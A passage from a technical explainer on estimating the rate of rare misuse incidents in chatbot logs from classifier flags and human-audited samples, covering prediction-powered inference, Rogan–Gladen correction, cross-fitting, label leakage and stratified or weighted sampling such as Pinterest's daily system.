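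*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses the same squared correlation to rank automatic measures of translation quality by how much human grading they save when people compare two translation systems. A score of 0.4 means about 40% fewer human-graded passages for the same precision, and resampling experiments confirmed that the scores track the actual savings. Squaring removes the sign, so even a measure that is negatively correlated with human grades can save labels. Likewise, a classifier that mostly flagged harmless conversations and reliably skipped incidents would be as informative as one with an equally strong positive correlation, but its flags would get a negative weight.

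For yes/no flags, the rule also gives the most labels a developer can save, because according to Chen and colleagues, no asymptotically unbiased method that uses only the flags can do better than the best weight when samples are large. To save more, a developer needs a better classifier, or at least one that gives a score.

### Estimating the weight costs something too

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the best weight, but in practice the developer has to estimate it. *PPI++* does so from the same labels that go into the incident rate. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the claim in *PPI++* that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data" is true only in the limit, as the number of labels grows. In a finite sample, error in the weight adds noise. If flags and labels are only weakly related, this noise outweighs the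 gain, and the developer would have done better to ignore the classifier.

For data that follow a bell curve, the flags help only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With 10,000 labels, that is about 0.01, which almost any working classifier would exceed. But this threshold is too optimistic for rare incidents, because nearly all the information about the weight comes from the eight flagged incidents in the sample. Mani and colleagues also derive a variance formula that is exact for any kind of data, for a version in which each half of the labels sets the weight for the other half. In the running example, their formula gives a saving of about 15% instead of 23%, and a margin of 0.057 points instead of 0.054. Estimating the weight therefore removes about a third of the saving, even with 10,000 labels.

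Using all the labels both to choose the weight and to estimate the rate has two drawbacks. First, it biases the estimate, because a sample with too many flagged incidents produces both a larger weight and a larger deduction. In the example, the bias is about −0.003 points, or 3% of the true rate. That is small next to the margin of error, but it lowers the reported rate, and a regulator should know about it. Second, the usual variance formula treats the weight as if it were known in advance, so the computed interval is narrower than the one from labels alone even when the estimate is less precise.

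Mani and colleagues tested this on predictions from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, where the correlation between prediction and label was 0.81. With 20 labels, reusing the labels gave intervals that contained the true value 87% of the time. Splitting the labels gave wider intervals that contained it more often. Any serious audit would use far more than 20 labels, but a sample of 10,000 conversations with only ten incidents may behave more like a small sample.

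A developer can avoid both problems by fixing the weight before it draws the sample. The best weight is close to the precision, which staff learn from routine reviews of flags. Checking 1,000 random flags from the previous quarter would estimate it to within about 3 percentage points. If precision has changed since then, the interval will be somewhat wider than necessary, but the estimate will still be unbiased.

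### Correcting with recall and the false positive rate

Another way to correct the flag count, which may seem more natural, is to solve the earlier flag-rate equation for the incident rate:

incident rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. With the true values from the running example, it gives the true rate exactly: (0.2798% − 0.2%) / (80% − 0.2%) = 0.10%.

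The developer doesn't know the true values, though, and has to estimate them from the audited sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the resulting variance. Write r for the recall, a for the false positive rate, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of labelled incidents and non-incidents. When the flags cover the whole log, the variance is approximately

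[ (1 − θ)² a(1 − a)/n₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/n₁ ] / (r − a)²

With 10 incidents and 9,990 non-incidents, the margin of error is 0.114 points, the largest so far. The recall estimate is a weak point because it rests on only ten incidents, of which the classifier flagged eight. That result is compatible with a true recall of about 49% to 94%. If everything else in the formula stays the same, the estimated incident rate is 0.16% at the lowest recall in that range and 0.09% at the highest.

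Uncertainty about the false positive rate affects the estimate even more. Twenty false flags among 9,990 harmless conversations are compatible with a rate from roughly 0.11% to 0.29%. The upper value is higher than the flag rate, so using it in the formula would give a negative number of incidents. The estimate is this sensitive because the formula subtracts one small number from another of nearly the same size, then divides by a number below 1, which magnifies any remaining error.

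Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that Rogan–Gladen is the weighted estimate with λ = 1/(recall − false positive rate). For a classifier that does better than chance, this weight is at least 1 and grows as the classifier gets worse, whereas the best weight shrinks toward zero. All four estimates therefore differ only in how much weight they give to the flags. The last column of this table shows what each estimate would be if the sample happened to contain 26 false flags instead of 20.

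| Method | Weight on the flags | Margin of error (points) | Estimate with 26 false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | ±0.062 | 0.100% |
| Best weight | 0.29 | ±0.054 | 0.083% |
| Full correction | 1 | ±0.092 | 0.040% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.25 | ±0.114 | 0.025% |

Rogan–Gladen does not directly use the best single piece of evidence about the incident rate, which is that 10 of the 10,000 sampled conversations were incidents. Leaving out the share of incidents would be sensible if the labelled conversations were not a random sample of the log. For instance, a developer might assemble 500 known incidents and 5,000 harmless conversations to measure its classifier. The share of incidents in that set would not estimate the rate in the log, but the classifier's recall and false positive rate might still apply to the log. Lee and colleagues prefer the method for this reason. They show that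 if the classifier's error rates are the same in the labelled set and the log, Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased even when incidents are more common in one than in the other, while the difference estimator does not. This matters when a developer reuses a correction from an earlier quarter.

Recall estimated from known incidents tends to be too high, because most of those incidents are known through a flag or a user complaint. The estimated incident rate will then be too low.

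### What the comparisons found

Researchers have compared the two approaches in a related field, where language models act as "judges" that grade other models' answers. The judge's verdict corresponds to the flag, a person's verdict to the label, and the share of correct answers to the incident rate.

Lee and colleagues tested Rogan–Gladen in 10,000 simulation runs, each with 1,000 answers to grade and 200 labels. The simulated judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Their 95% intervals, which include an adjustment for small samples, covered the true value about 95% of the time across rates from 0 to 100%. Intervals from the judge's raw verdicts almost never covered it. They then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two chatbots' answers, to estimate how often each of six models wins, and coverage was between 95% and 99%.

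Rogan–Gladen can therefore give valid intervals, but Lee and colleagues found that the judge must be very accurate for it to beat labels alone when incidents are rare. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer helps only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. With 99% accuracy, the lower limit is still about 1%, ten times the incident rate in the running example. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat human votes alone, although one was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

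In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples the full correction is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, that the two are equally precise only when the judge is perfect, and that the best weight is at least as precise as both. They also simulated data sets of 2,000 answers, with 20, 100 or 200 labels on average and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. The best weight typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the full correction did. With the worst judges, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those with the best weight.

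They also ran the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. In each of 1,000 trials, they treated a random tenth of the votes as labels, hid the rest, and computed 90% intervals.

| Method | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight | Close to 90% | 0.27–0.30 |
| Full correction | Slightly above 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |

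A win rate must lie between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.96 wide gives almost no information. Lee and colleagues' Rogan–Gladen intervals on the same site were only 0.18 to 0.27 wide, even at the stricter 95% level, but the data and judges were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Chen, Lu and colleagues had fewer than 50 labels per pair, and their judges' recall exceeded their false positive rate by only 0.14 to 0.46. Rogan–Gladen performs worst under these conditions.

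Fiedler's test shows that a better method can still give a wrong answer. He compared two small language models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, where the true difference in accuracy was 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge and separate labels for each model, Rogan–Gladen put the difference between −63.5 and +52.8 points. With the same doubled labelling budget, the *PPI++* interval ran from 9.0 to 19.5 points, which was much narrower but excluded the true difference. The judge was barely better than chance on one model's answers, and Fiedler advises distrusting every estimate in that situation. The labelled questions are the more likely cause of the error, since *PPI++* relies on the labels when the judge is poor, and a second judge led to nearly the same wrong answer. On mathematics questions, where the judge was better and the true difference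 was 0.3 points, both intervals contained the true difference, and the *PPI++* interval was about a third as wide.

The true rates in these experiments were all either zero or at least 5%, so their interval widths don't apply to incidents that occur once in a thousand conversations. The ranking in the running example comes from the variance formulas, which apply at any true rate but describe only the spread of the estimates. They can't guarantee that an interval built from ten incidents has its stated coverage.

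Rogan–Gladen also can't be applied directly to a classifier that gives scores, because recall and the false positive rate are defined only once someone has set a threshold. The weighting approach extends easily to scores. The developer replaces each score with the estimated share of incidents among conversations with similar scores, then applies the full correction. When Chen, Lu and colleagues simulated ratings on a three-point scale, every version of the correction kept its coverage, and the versions that estimated a separate average for each rating or fitted a flexible curve gave the narrowest intervals. A developer that stores only yes/no flags loses this gain in precision. For example, if one flagged conversation in ten has a very high score and nearly all of those are incidents, the score separates them from the many false flags near the threshold, whereas a single weight of 0.29 treats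 every flagged conversation the same.

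## Training the classifier on the labels that correct it

The debiased estimate is unbiased only if the developer finalizes the classifier before using the audited labels. But a safety team that has paid reviewers to label 10,000 conversations will want to train the classifier on those labels too. If it does, the classifier will probably make fewer errors on the audited conversations than on the rest of the log, so the correction will be too small.

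In the extreme case, the classifier memorises the labels and flags only the 10 conversations that reviewers labelled as incidents. It makes no errors on the audited sample, so the correction is zero. It flags 10 of the 10,000,000 conversations in the log, so the developer reports an incident rate of 0.0001%, a thousandth of the true rate. The margin of error is also zero, because it depends on how much the errors in the sample vary. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that if a model reproduces every label in its training data, the debiased estimate is just the average of the model's predictions.

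Milder overfitting also biases the estimate. Suppose training on the audited labels halves the classifier's errors in the sample and changes nothing elsewhere. The classifier then makes 10 false flags and misses 1 incident in the sample, where it would make about 20 false flags and miss about 2 incidents in a fresh one. The estimated rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true 0.10%, and its 95% interval of about 0.12% to 0.25% excludes the true rate. This estimate is too high because most of the classifier's errors are false flags, whereas the lookup table's was too low because the table missed nearly every incident in the log.

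*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake double-dipping and counts it among the most important practical pitfalls of PPI.

### Cross-fitting step by step

Cross-fitting lets the developer train on every label without testing any classifier on its own training data. With 10,000 labels and ten groups, it works like this:

1. Shuffle the audited conversations and split them into ten groups, called *folds*, of 1,000 each.
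2. Set one fold aside and train a classifier on the other 9,000 labels.
3. Run this classifier on the 1,000 conversations in the held-out fold and record each error (flag − label).
4. Run the same classifier over the whole log and record its flag rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other nine folds.
6. Average the ten flag rates, then subtract the average of the 10,000 recorded errors.

Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced this version of PPI and named it cross-prediction. Write K for the number of folds, n for the number of labels, fⱼ for the classifier that leaves out fold j, and Fⱼ for its flag rate over the log. Then

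cross-fitted estimate = (1/K) Σⱼ Fⱼ − (1/n) Σⱼ Σ_{i in fold j} (fⱼ(i) − yᵢ)

The developer finishes training classifier j before testing it on fold j, which is a random sample of conversations not used in that training. Each fold therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the incident rate, as in the basic correction, and the average of all ten is also unbiased. Strictly, the proof assumes that the log and the labelled conversations are separate samples, but with one label per thousand logged conversations, the difference is negligible. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the average is unbiased for any training algorithm, even if the folds' estimates are not independent. The estimates here are not independent because any two of the ten classifiers share 8,000 of their 9,000 training labels.

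Within each fold, the developer has to repeat every choice that depends on the labels, including the flagging threshold. Running ten classifiers over 10,000,000 conversations also takes a lot of compute. A variant that needs less compute trains one more classifier on all 10,000 labels and runs only that one over the log, but the correction still comes from the other ten, which differ slightly from it. If the full classifier flagged 0.30% of the log, the other ten averaged 0.28%, and the correction stayed the same, the estimate would be 0.02 percentage points too high, a fifth of the true rate.

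### The interval and the stability condition

The margin of error comes from the held-out errors:

cross-fitted estimate ± 1.96 × √(Var(held-out errors)/n)

Chernozhukov and colleagues add a term for the unlabelled data, which the developer can again drop. Zrnic and Candès estimate the variance by training extra models on random subsets of the labels and measuring each model's errors on the labels left out. They used 30 extra models in their synthetic tests. The flags can still have a weight below 1. In their work on power analysis, Chen and colleagues show that the formula for the best weight still applies when the average of the K classifiers replaces the single classifier.

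The textbook formula assumes independent errors, but here each label helps to train nine of the ten classifiers. Zrnic and Candès prove that the interval still reaches its stated coverage in large samples if the classifiers are *stable*. Let f̄ be the average of the classifiers that the developer would get by repeating the training on many independent samples. The condition is that, as n grows,

√(K × Var(f₁ − f̄)) → 0

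The average classifier f̄ can be inaccurate, as long as each trained classifier ends up close to it. With a fixed number of folds, the variance can shrink arbitrarily slowly, but it has to shrink faster if the number of folds grows with the sample, as it does when each fold is a single conversation. Zrnic and Candès acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify for complex models, and rely on experiments to show that coverage holds.

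For rare incidents, the classifiers can agree on nearly every conversation and still be unstable. Suppose each one flags 0.28% of the log, but any two share only half their flags. Any two then agree on 99.7% of conversations, but the 0.28% on which they disagree is more than the 0.22% that a single classifier gets wrong. A developer can count these disagreements with little extra work, because it has already run all ten classifiers over the log. The count will understate the instability, though, since the classifiers share most of their training labels.

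### One split or ten folds

A simpler way to avoid double-dipping is to train on some of the labels and measure errors only on the rest. The estimate is unbiased, and the interval doesn't need the stability condition, because the errors are independent once the classifier is fixed. But training on half the labels makes the margin of error 41% wider than if the same classifier had come from elsewhere. Training on a tenth widens it by only 5%, but those 1,000 labels contain only one incident on average.

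Zrnic and Candès compared cross-prediction with a single split and with labels alone. Their main test estimated how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015, using 3,192 parcels of land with reliable labels. In each of 100 trials, they kept the labels of 319, 638 or 957 random parcels and hid the rest. They used the kept labels to fine-tune a model that predicts forest cover from satellite images. The single split used a tenth of these labels for fine-tuning, while cross-prediction divided them into ten folds.

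Cross-prediction met the 90% coverage target with narrower intervals than either alternative. With 319 labels, the endpoints of its intervals also varied about a fifth less from trial to trial. When Zrnic and Candès trained on all the labels without folds, coverage fell below the target, though the shortfall shrank as the number of labels grew. Leaving out the correction altogether lowered coverage more. With only 100 trials, however, a method with a true coverage of 90% could easily score anywhere from 84% to 96%.

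Their other tests mostly agree. On census data for 377,575 Californians, a single split gave wider intervals than the labels alone, and cross-prediction gave narrower ones. On 167,434 galaxy images, both methods gave narrower intervals than the labels alone, and cross-prediction gave the narrowest. On synthetic data where the inputs were unrelated to the outcome, the labels alone did best. The galaxy test started from 10,000 labels, as in the running example, but 26% of the galaxies were spirals, the type being counted. Its smallest training sets therefore drew on about 2,600 positive examples, while the incident log would supply ten.

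Results are worse with few labels. In *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, Lee and Kim (2026) simulated an outcome that followed one of two wavy curves plus random noise, and fitted the curve with a flexible regression method. The table gives the coverage of their nominal 95% intervals over 10,000 runs of each setting.

| Curve | Labels | Labels reused, no folds | Cross-fitting | Labels alone |
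|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 of 2,000 | 87.1% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| First | 50 of 500 | 57.9% | 91.7% | 94.7% |
| Second | 200 of 2,000 | 78.6% | 93.4% | 94.6% |
| Second | 50 of 500 | 41.8% | 91.3% | 94.2% |

Using the same labels to train and correct the classifier mainly affected the intervals here. With 50 labels on the first curve, the estimates were about as accurate with cross-fitting as without it, but the intervals without it were less than half as long. Cross-fitting restored most of the lost coverage, though with 50 labels coverage was still three or four percentage points below the target. A regulator should therefore not treat the use of cross-fitting as proof that a 95% interval from a small sample contains the true value 95% of the time.

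Lee and Kim also tested keeping a single model and widening its interval to account for the reuse, which restored coverage about as well as folds did. But the adjustment depends on the type of model, and they worked it out only for the regression method in their simulations, so a developer couldn't simply apply it to a neural network.

### What ten incidents can teach a classifier

In the running example, the audited sample contains about ten incidents. If the sample is split into ten folds, each fold has one incident on average, and three or four folds will probably have none. Each classifier trains on about nine incidents.

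The audit's nine incidents are far too few to train a misuse classifier from scratch, and they add little to the training data for an existing one. Staff who check every flag already confirm 8,000 incidents a quarter, so the audit would add only about 0.1% to that total. The two incidents the classifier missed are more valuable because flag reviews never find such cases, and engineers should read them. But training on two examples won't do much to help the classifier catch the 2,000 incidents it misses.

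Small numbers also make the classifiers unstable. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 incidents in the log are scams with cloned voices, so the sample contains one such scam on average. Suppose also, generously, that a classifier can recognise all of them after training on a single example.

| Cloned-voice scams in the sample | Chance | Estimated rate of such scams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0 |
| One | 37% | 0.019% |
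| Two or more | 26% | Usually 0.010% |

The true rate is 0.010%. If the sample has no example of these scams, none of the classifiers flags them and the correction adds nothing, so the estimate is zero. If the sample has one example, nine of the ten classifiers train on it and flag all 1,000 scams in the log. The tenth is tested on the example and misses it, so the correction adds the scam again, and the estimate is nearly double the true rate. The proof establishes that the estimates average to the true rate over many samples, but the regulator has only one sample.

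Cross-fitting can also make the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. On Lee and Kim's second curve with 50 labels, cross-fitted intervals were twice as wide as those from the labels alone. Lee and Kim (2026), in *MEC*, also found wider intervals for two of the four learning methods they tried in a separate simulation with 1,000 unlabelled cases and 100 labels.

### When to freeze the classifier

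For rare incidents, the developer should usually freeze the classifier before drawing the audited sample. The developer can train it on past incidents, red-team exercises and routine flag reviews, then hold the model, the threshold and the weight on the flags constant. A frozen classifier requires only one pass over the log and no stability condition, and all 10,000 labels can be used to measure its errors.

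Song and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the training data not overlap with the data used for the estimate. If the developer wants only the rate in a fixed log, finishing training before drawing the random sample is enough. The classifier may have memorised some conversations from this quarter's flag reviews, but the sample will contain them in roughly the same proportion as the log does, so the correction remains unbiased.

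A frozen classifier can be crude and still give valid intervals. In Lee and Kim's simulations of the first curve with 50 labels, a two-level guess fixed in advance gave intervals with 94.6% coverage, compared with 57.9% for the model that reused its labels. The intervals from the two-level guess were about 6% longer than those from labels alone. Freezing the classifier removes one reason for the interval to fail, but it doesn't make the bell-curve approximation reliable with only ten incidents.

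Retraining makes more sense when incidents are common or when no classifier exists yet. If 5% of conversations met the definition, 10,000 labels would contain about 500 incidents, and each of ten classifiers could train on about 450 of them. The developer could benefit from cross-fitting much as the galaxy researchers did.

A developer can also keep the classifier frozen and use the labels only to recalibrate its scores with cross-fitting, for example by fitting a slope and an intercept. Chernozhukov and colleagues tried this on data from a trial that gave low-income adults monthly cash payments. They had a language model predict 14 outcomes for each participant and treated a tenth of the records as labelled. Compared with using labels alone, adding the model's raw predictions reduced the variance by 19.6% on average. Recalibrating the predictions increased the reduction by only about two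 points, to 21.7%, and adding participants' characteristics and further AI-generated features increased it to 27.6%. Coverage stayed close to 95% throughout. These outcomes were far more common than one in a thousand. The language model was also trained after the trial's results became public, so its predictions may have been unusually good.

If reviewers label conversations throughout the quarter, the developer can update the classifier as new labels arrive. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, prove that the estimate stays unbiased if the classifier used at each step depends only on earlier labels. Last week's labels may train this week's classifier, as long as nobody uses that classifier to recompute last week's correction. However, in tests on eight datasets, their adaptive method, which updates the classifier and also chooses what to label next, was sometimes less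 precise than simpler methods.

### How audited labels leak

Even without retraining a model, a team can bias its estimate by using the same audited sample to choose a classifier and to correct its flags. Suppose it has ten candidate classifiers with identical recall and false positive rates, but their false flags fall on different conversations. It picks the one with the fewest false flags in the audited sample. On average, that classifier will have about 13 false flags in this sample, but it would have 20 in a fresh one. The full correction then gives an incident rate of 0.17%, when the true rate is 0.10%. With a weight of 0.29 on the flags, the estimate is 0.12%, so a low weight reduces the error.

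Choosing a threshold by its errors on the audited sample causes the same problem, but usually to a lesser degree, because neighbouring thresholds flag mostly the same conversations. If the classifier is a language model, labels can also leak when an engineer pastes audited conversations into its prompt as examples. Chernozhukov and colleagues gave their model worked examples and excluded the participants used in them from the analysis.

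Leaks are harder to spot when they happen between quarters. Suppose a developer trains its second-quarter classifier on the first quarter's audited labels. The second-quarter estimate is fine if the developer corrects it with a new random sample. But to get a consistent trend, the developer may also run the new classifier on the first quarter's log and correct the result with the first quarter's labels. The revised first-quarter estimate then uses the same labels for training and correction, and part of any apparent trend may come from this leak. To prevent this, the developer can record which labels it used to train or tune each version, or permanently keep part of every audited sample out of training.

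When hundreds of accounts paste the same fraud prompt, near-identical conversations will land in both the training folds and the held-out fold. This causes no bias if conversations are drawn individually at random, because the log contains these near-copies in the same proportions. But if the developer samples users and reviews all their conversations, it has to keep each user's conversations in one fold. Otherwise the classifiers will be tested on users they trained on, and their errors will look smaller than they are for everyone else.

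## Choosing which conversations to review

In a simple random sample of 10,000 conversations, the roughly 28 flagged ones produce most of the margin of error, so it makes sense to review more flagged conversations. This doesn't bias the estimate if the developer knows every conversation's chance of selection and weights each label by the inverse of that chance.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately

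In *stratified sampling*, the developer divides the log into groups, called *strata*, and draws a separate random sample from each. Write Wₕ for the share of the log in stratum h, nₕ for the number of conversations reviewed there, and pₕ for the share of the stratum's conversations that are incidents. Then

stratified estimate = Σₕ Wₕ × (share of incidents among the nₕ reviewed)

variance = Σₕ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ

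Suppose the developer spends 2,000 of its 10,000 reviews on flagged conversations and 8,000 on unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the log | 27,980 | 9,972,020 |
| Conversations reviewed | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance of selection | 7.1% | 0.08% |
| Conversations each review stands for | 14 | 1,247 |
| Incidents expected in the sample | 572 | 1.6 |
| Margin of error from this stratum (points) | ±0.006 | ±0.031 |

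The combined margin is ±0.031 percentage points, half the ±0.062 of a simple random sample with no classifier. But the estimate of missed incidents depends on how many reviewers find among the 8,000 unflagged conversations, and they can expect to find an average of only 1.6 incidents there. The estimated incident rate is 0.105% if they find two and 0.092% if they find one. There is a 20% chance that they find none, in which case the formula gives 0.08%, plus or minus 0.006 points, an interval that excludes the true rate.

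We can write the same estimate with one weight per conversation. If πᵢ is the probability of selecting conversation i, and N is the number of conversations in the log, then

estimate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the reviewed conversations

Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. Here a flagged incident counts as 14 incidents and an unflagged one as 1,247. Without the weights, the developer would report an incident rate of 5.7%, the share of reviewed conversations that were incidents, which is 57 times the true rate.

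### Why reviewing flags cannot reveal missed incidents

The weighted estimate is unbiased because an incident with selection probability πᵢ adds 1/πᵢ to the sum if it is selected, so on average it adds 1. If πᵢ is zero for some incidents, reviewers never select them and the estimate is too low on average, however many samples the developer draws.

If reviewers read only flagged conversations, incidents that were never flagged have no chance of being reviewed. Suppose two logs have the same 27,980 flagged conversations, but one has no missed incidents and the other has 90,000, so their true incident rates are 0.08% and 0.98%. Reviewers would see the same conversations in both cases and report the same numbers. Reading more flagged conversations, or reading them more carefully, wouldn't reveal the difference.

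Routine flag reviews can still count toward the flagged stratum's sample if staff read either all the flags or a random selection. If they read the most alarming ones first, the share of incidents among those reviews will be higher than the share among all flags. If they read all 27,980, the flagged stratum has no sampling error, and the developer can use the entire audit for unflagged conversations. The margin is then ±0.028 points, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty in the 2,000/8,000 design comes from incidents that were not flagged.

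### The best split

Moving one review from one stratum to another raises the variance in the first and lowers it in the second. At the best split these changes cancel. Write σₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) for the spread of the labels in stratum h. One extra review there lowers the variance by about Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ², and setting this equal across strata gives

nₕ = n × Wₕσₕ / Σⱼ Wⱼσⱼ

lowest variance = (Σₕ Wₕσₕ)² / n

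This rule is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics Canada, credits *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) with laying the foundations of probability sampling. In the running example, the rule assigns 822 reviews to flagged conversations and 9,178 to the rest.

| Flagged reviewed | Unflagged reviewed | Missed incidents expected | Margin (points) |
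|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 9,972 | 2.0 | ±0.054 |
| 822 | 9,178 | 1.8 | ±0.030 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 1.6 | ±0.031 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 | ±0.039 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.2 | ±0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

The first row is *proportional allocation*, which reviews the same fraction of every stratum. It gives the same margin as the best-weighted estimate from a simple random sample.

In *Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation*, Zuev (2013) names two drawbacks of the optimal rule, and both apply here. The rule depends on the spread within each stratum, which nobody knows beforehand, and a survey that measures several things usually has no split that is best for all of them. The developer knows each stratum's size and learns the precision of its flags from routine reviews, but the spread among unflagged conversations depends on how many incidents the classifier missed, which the audit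 is meant to find out. A developer that counts fraud, weapons planning and child abuse from one sample will also have to compromise between three different best splits.

A rough guess is enough. If the developer guesses 200 or 20,000 missed incidents when there are really 2,000, the margin rises only from ±0.030 to ±0.032, because the split depends on the square root of the guess and the variance changes slowly near its minimum.

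Estimating the spread from a small pilot sample is riskier. A pilot of 1,000 unflagged conversations has an 82% chance of containing no missed incidents. If it contains none, the estimated spread is zero, and the formula assigns every remaining review to flagged conversations. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) describes the same weakness in experiments that use a pilot to decide how to divide participants between two treatments. These experiments use the pilot's variances as if they were the true ones, which can fail badly when the pilot happens to show almost no variation. Cai and Rafi (2022) found in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* that an optimal split estimated from a small pilot can do worse than an even one, particularly when outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that rare extreme values produce much of the variance. The labels of unflagged conversations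 in the example have a kurtosis of about 5,000, compared with 3 for a bell curve.

A developer should choose a pessimistic guess before drawing the sample and set aside a minimum number of reviews for unflagged conversations, whatever earlier audits found.

### Using scores to form more strata

If the classifier gives scores, the developer can also divide the unflagged conversations into borderline and low-scoring groups. Suppose 100,000 unflagged conversations score just below the threshold and include 1,500 of the 2,000 missed incidents. The best split of reviews is then about 1,330 flagged, 1,280 borderline and 7,390 low-scoring conversations, and the margin falls to ±0.019 points.

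Reviewers would find about 19 missed incidents in the borderline stratum, which is an improvement. But they would expect to find only 0.4 of the 500 incidents in the low-scoring stratum, with a 69% chance of finding none, and the narrower margin depends even more heavily on that stratum.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much each use of scores contributes. They took data that people had already labelled, hid the labels, and revealed them only for the items each method selected. Three datasets recorded which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and a fourth recorded whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers. In the main tests, each method could use a quarter of the labels.

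Dividing the items into ten score bands, with proportional allocation, substantially reduced the mean squared error. Without the bands, the error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and more than twice as high for at least ten of the 19 systems. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) had proposed a further correction in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, which computes a debiased estimate inside each stratum, with a separate weight on the predictions in each. But Liu and colleagues found that after ten-band stratification, even the best possible linear correction using the scores would have reduced the error by only 1% to 5%. With yes/no flags and one stratum for each value, such a correction would change nothing, because every conversation in a stratum has the same flag.

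Unequal allocation had larger effects, both good and bad. Liu and colleagues used the scores to predict where human labels would vary most and shifted more of the labels there. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for one. The scores in that system's top band were close to 1, so the rule cut the band's quota from 25 labels to five, but people judged only 77% of the band's answers to be supported. Making the scores artificially more confident increased the error in 26 of 27 tests.

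Using a pilot didn't reliably solve this problem. Adjusting the quotas cautiously with pilot labels reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight tests on the preference data. When the pilot labels were pooled with the rest, the ordinary 95% intervals for the 19 systems covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation within score bands. That is sensible for common outcomes, but it would lose most of the benefit when incidents are rare. In the running example, labels vary about 32 times as much among flagged conversations as among unflagged ones, and proportional allocation would leave the margin at ±0.054 points. Moving reviews toward flagged conversations is clearly worthwhile, but not to the point of leaving too few for low-scoring conversations because the classifier is confident about them.

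### Pinterest's daily sample

The fullest published example of weighted sampling for harmful content is the system that Dobi and colleagues describe at Pinterest, which has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that went to violating content. Instead of forming strata, it gives every item its own weight:

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

Here Cⱼ is the number of views of item j that day, sⱼ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and ε is a small positive floor. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and both equal 1 in production. An item with no score gets a substitute score, such as the day's median, so new content stays in the sampling frame.

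The probability of picking item j on a single draw is pⱼ = wⱼ/Σₖwₖ. For m draws with labels Yᵢ (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise), the estimate is

θ̂ = Σ(CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/pᵢ)

The risk score affects which items Pinterest selects, but dividing by pᵢ removes its influence on the expected result, apart from a small bias that comes from dividing one estimate by another. To compute the interval, the system calculates eᵢ = (CᵢYᵢ − θ̂Cᵢ)/pᵢ for each draw. With X̄ for the average of Cᵢ/pᵢ and ē for the average of eᵢ, the daily 95% interval is

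θ̂ ± 1.96 × √[Σ(eᵢ − ē)² / (m(m − 1))] / X̄

These formulas assume that the system can draw an item more than once. It can also sample without repeats by giving each item j a random key, −log(U)/wⱼ with U uniform between 0 and 1, and keeping the m items with the smallest keys. Engineers can run this on a stream of data without holding the whole day's content in memory.

Adding the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, with the same labelling budget. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% between two weekly averages. It keeps the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare these violations are. A language model assigns most of the labels, and its mistakes add error that the intervals around the estimates don't include.

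Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by a further 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate. Making the scores much less informative widened the interval by 63%, though the estimates stayed accurate on average.

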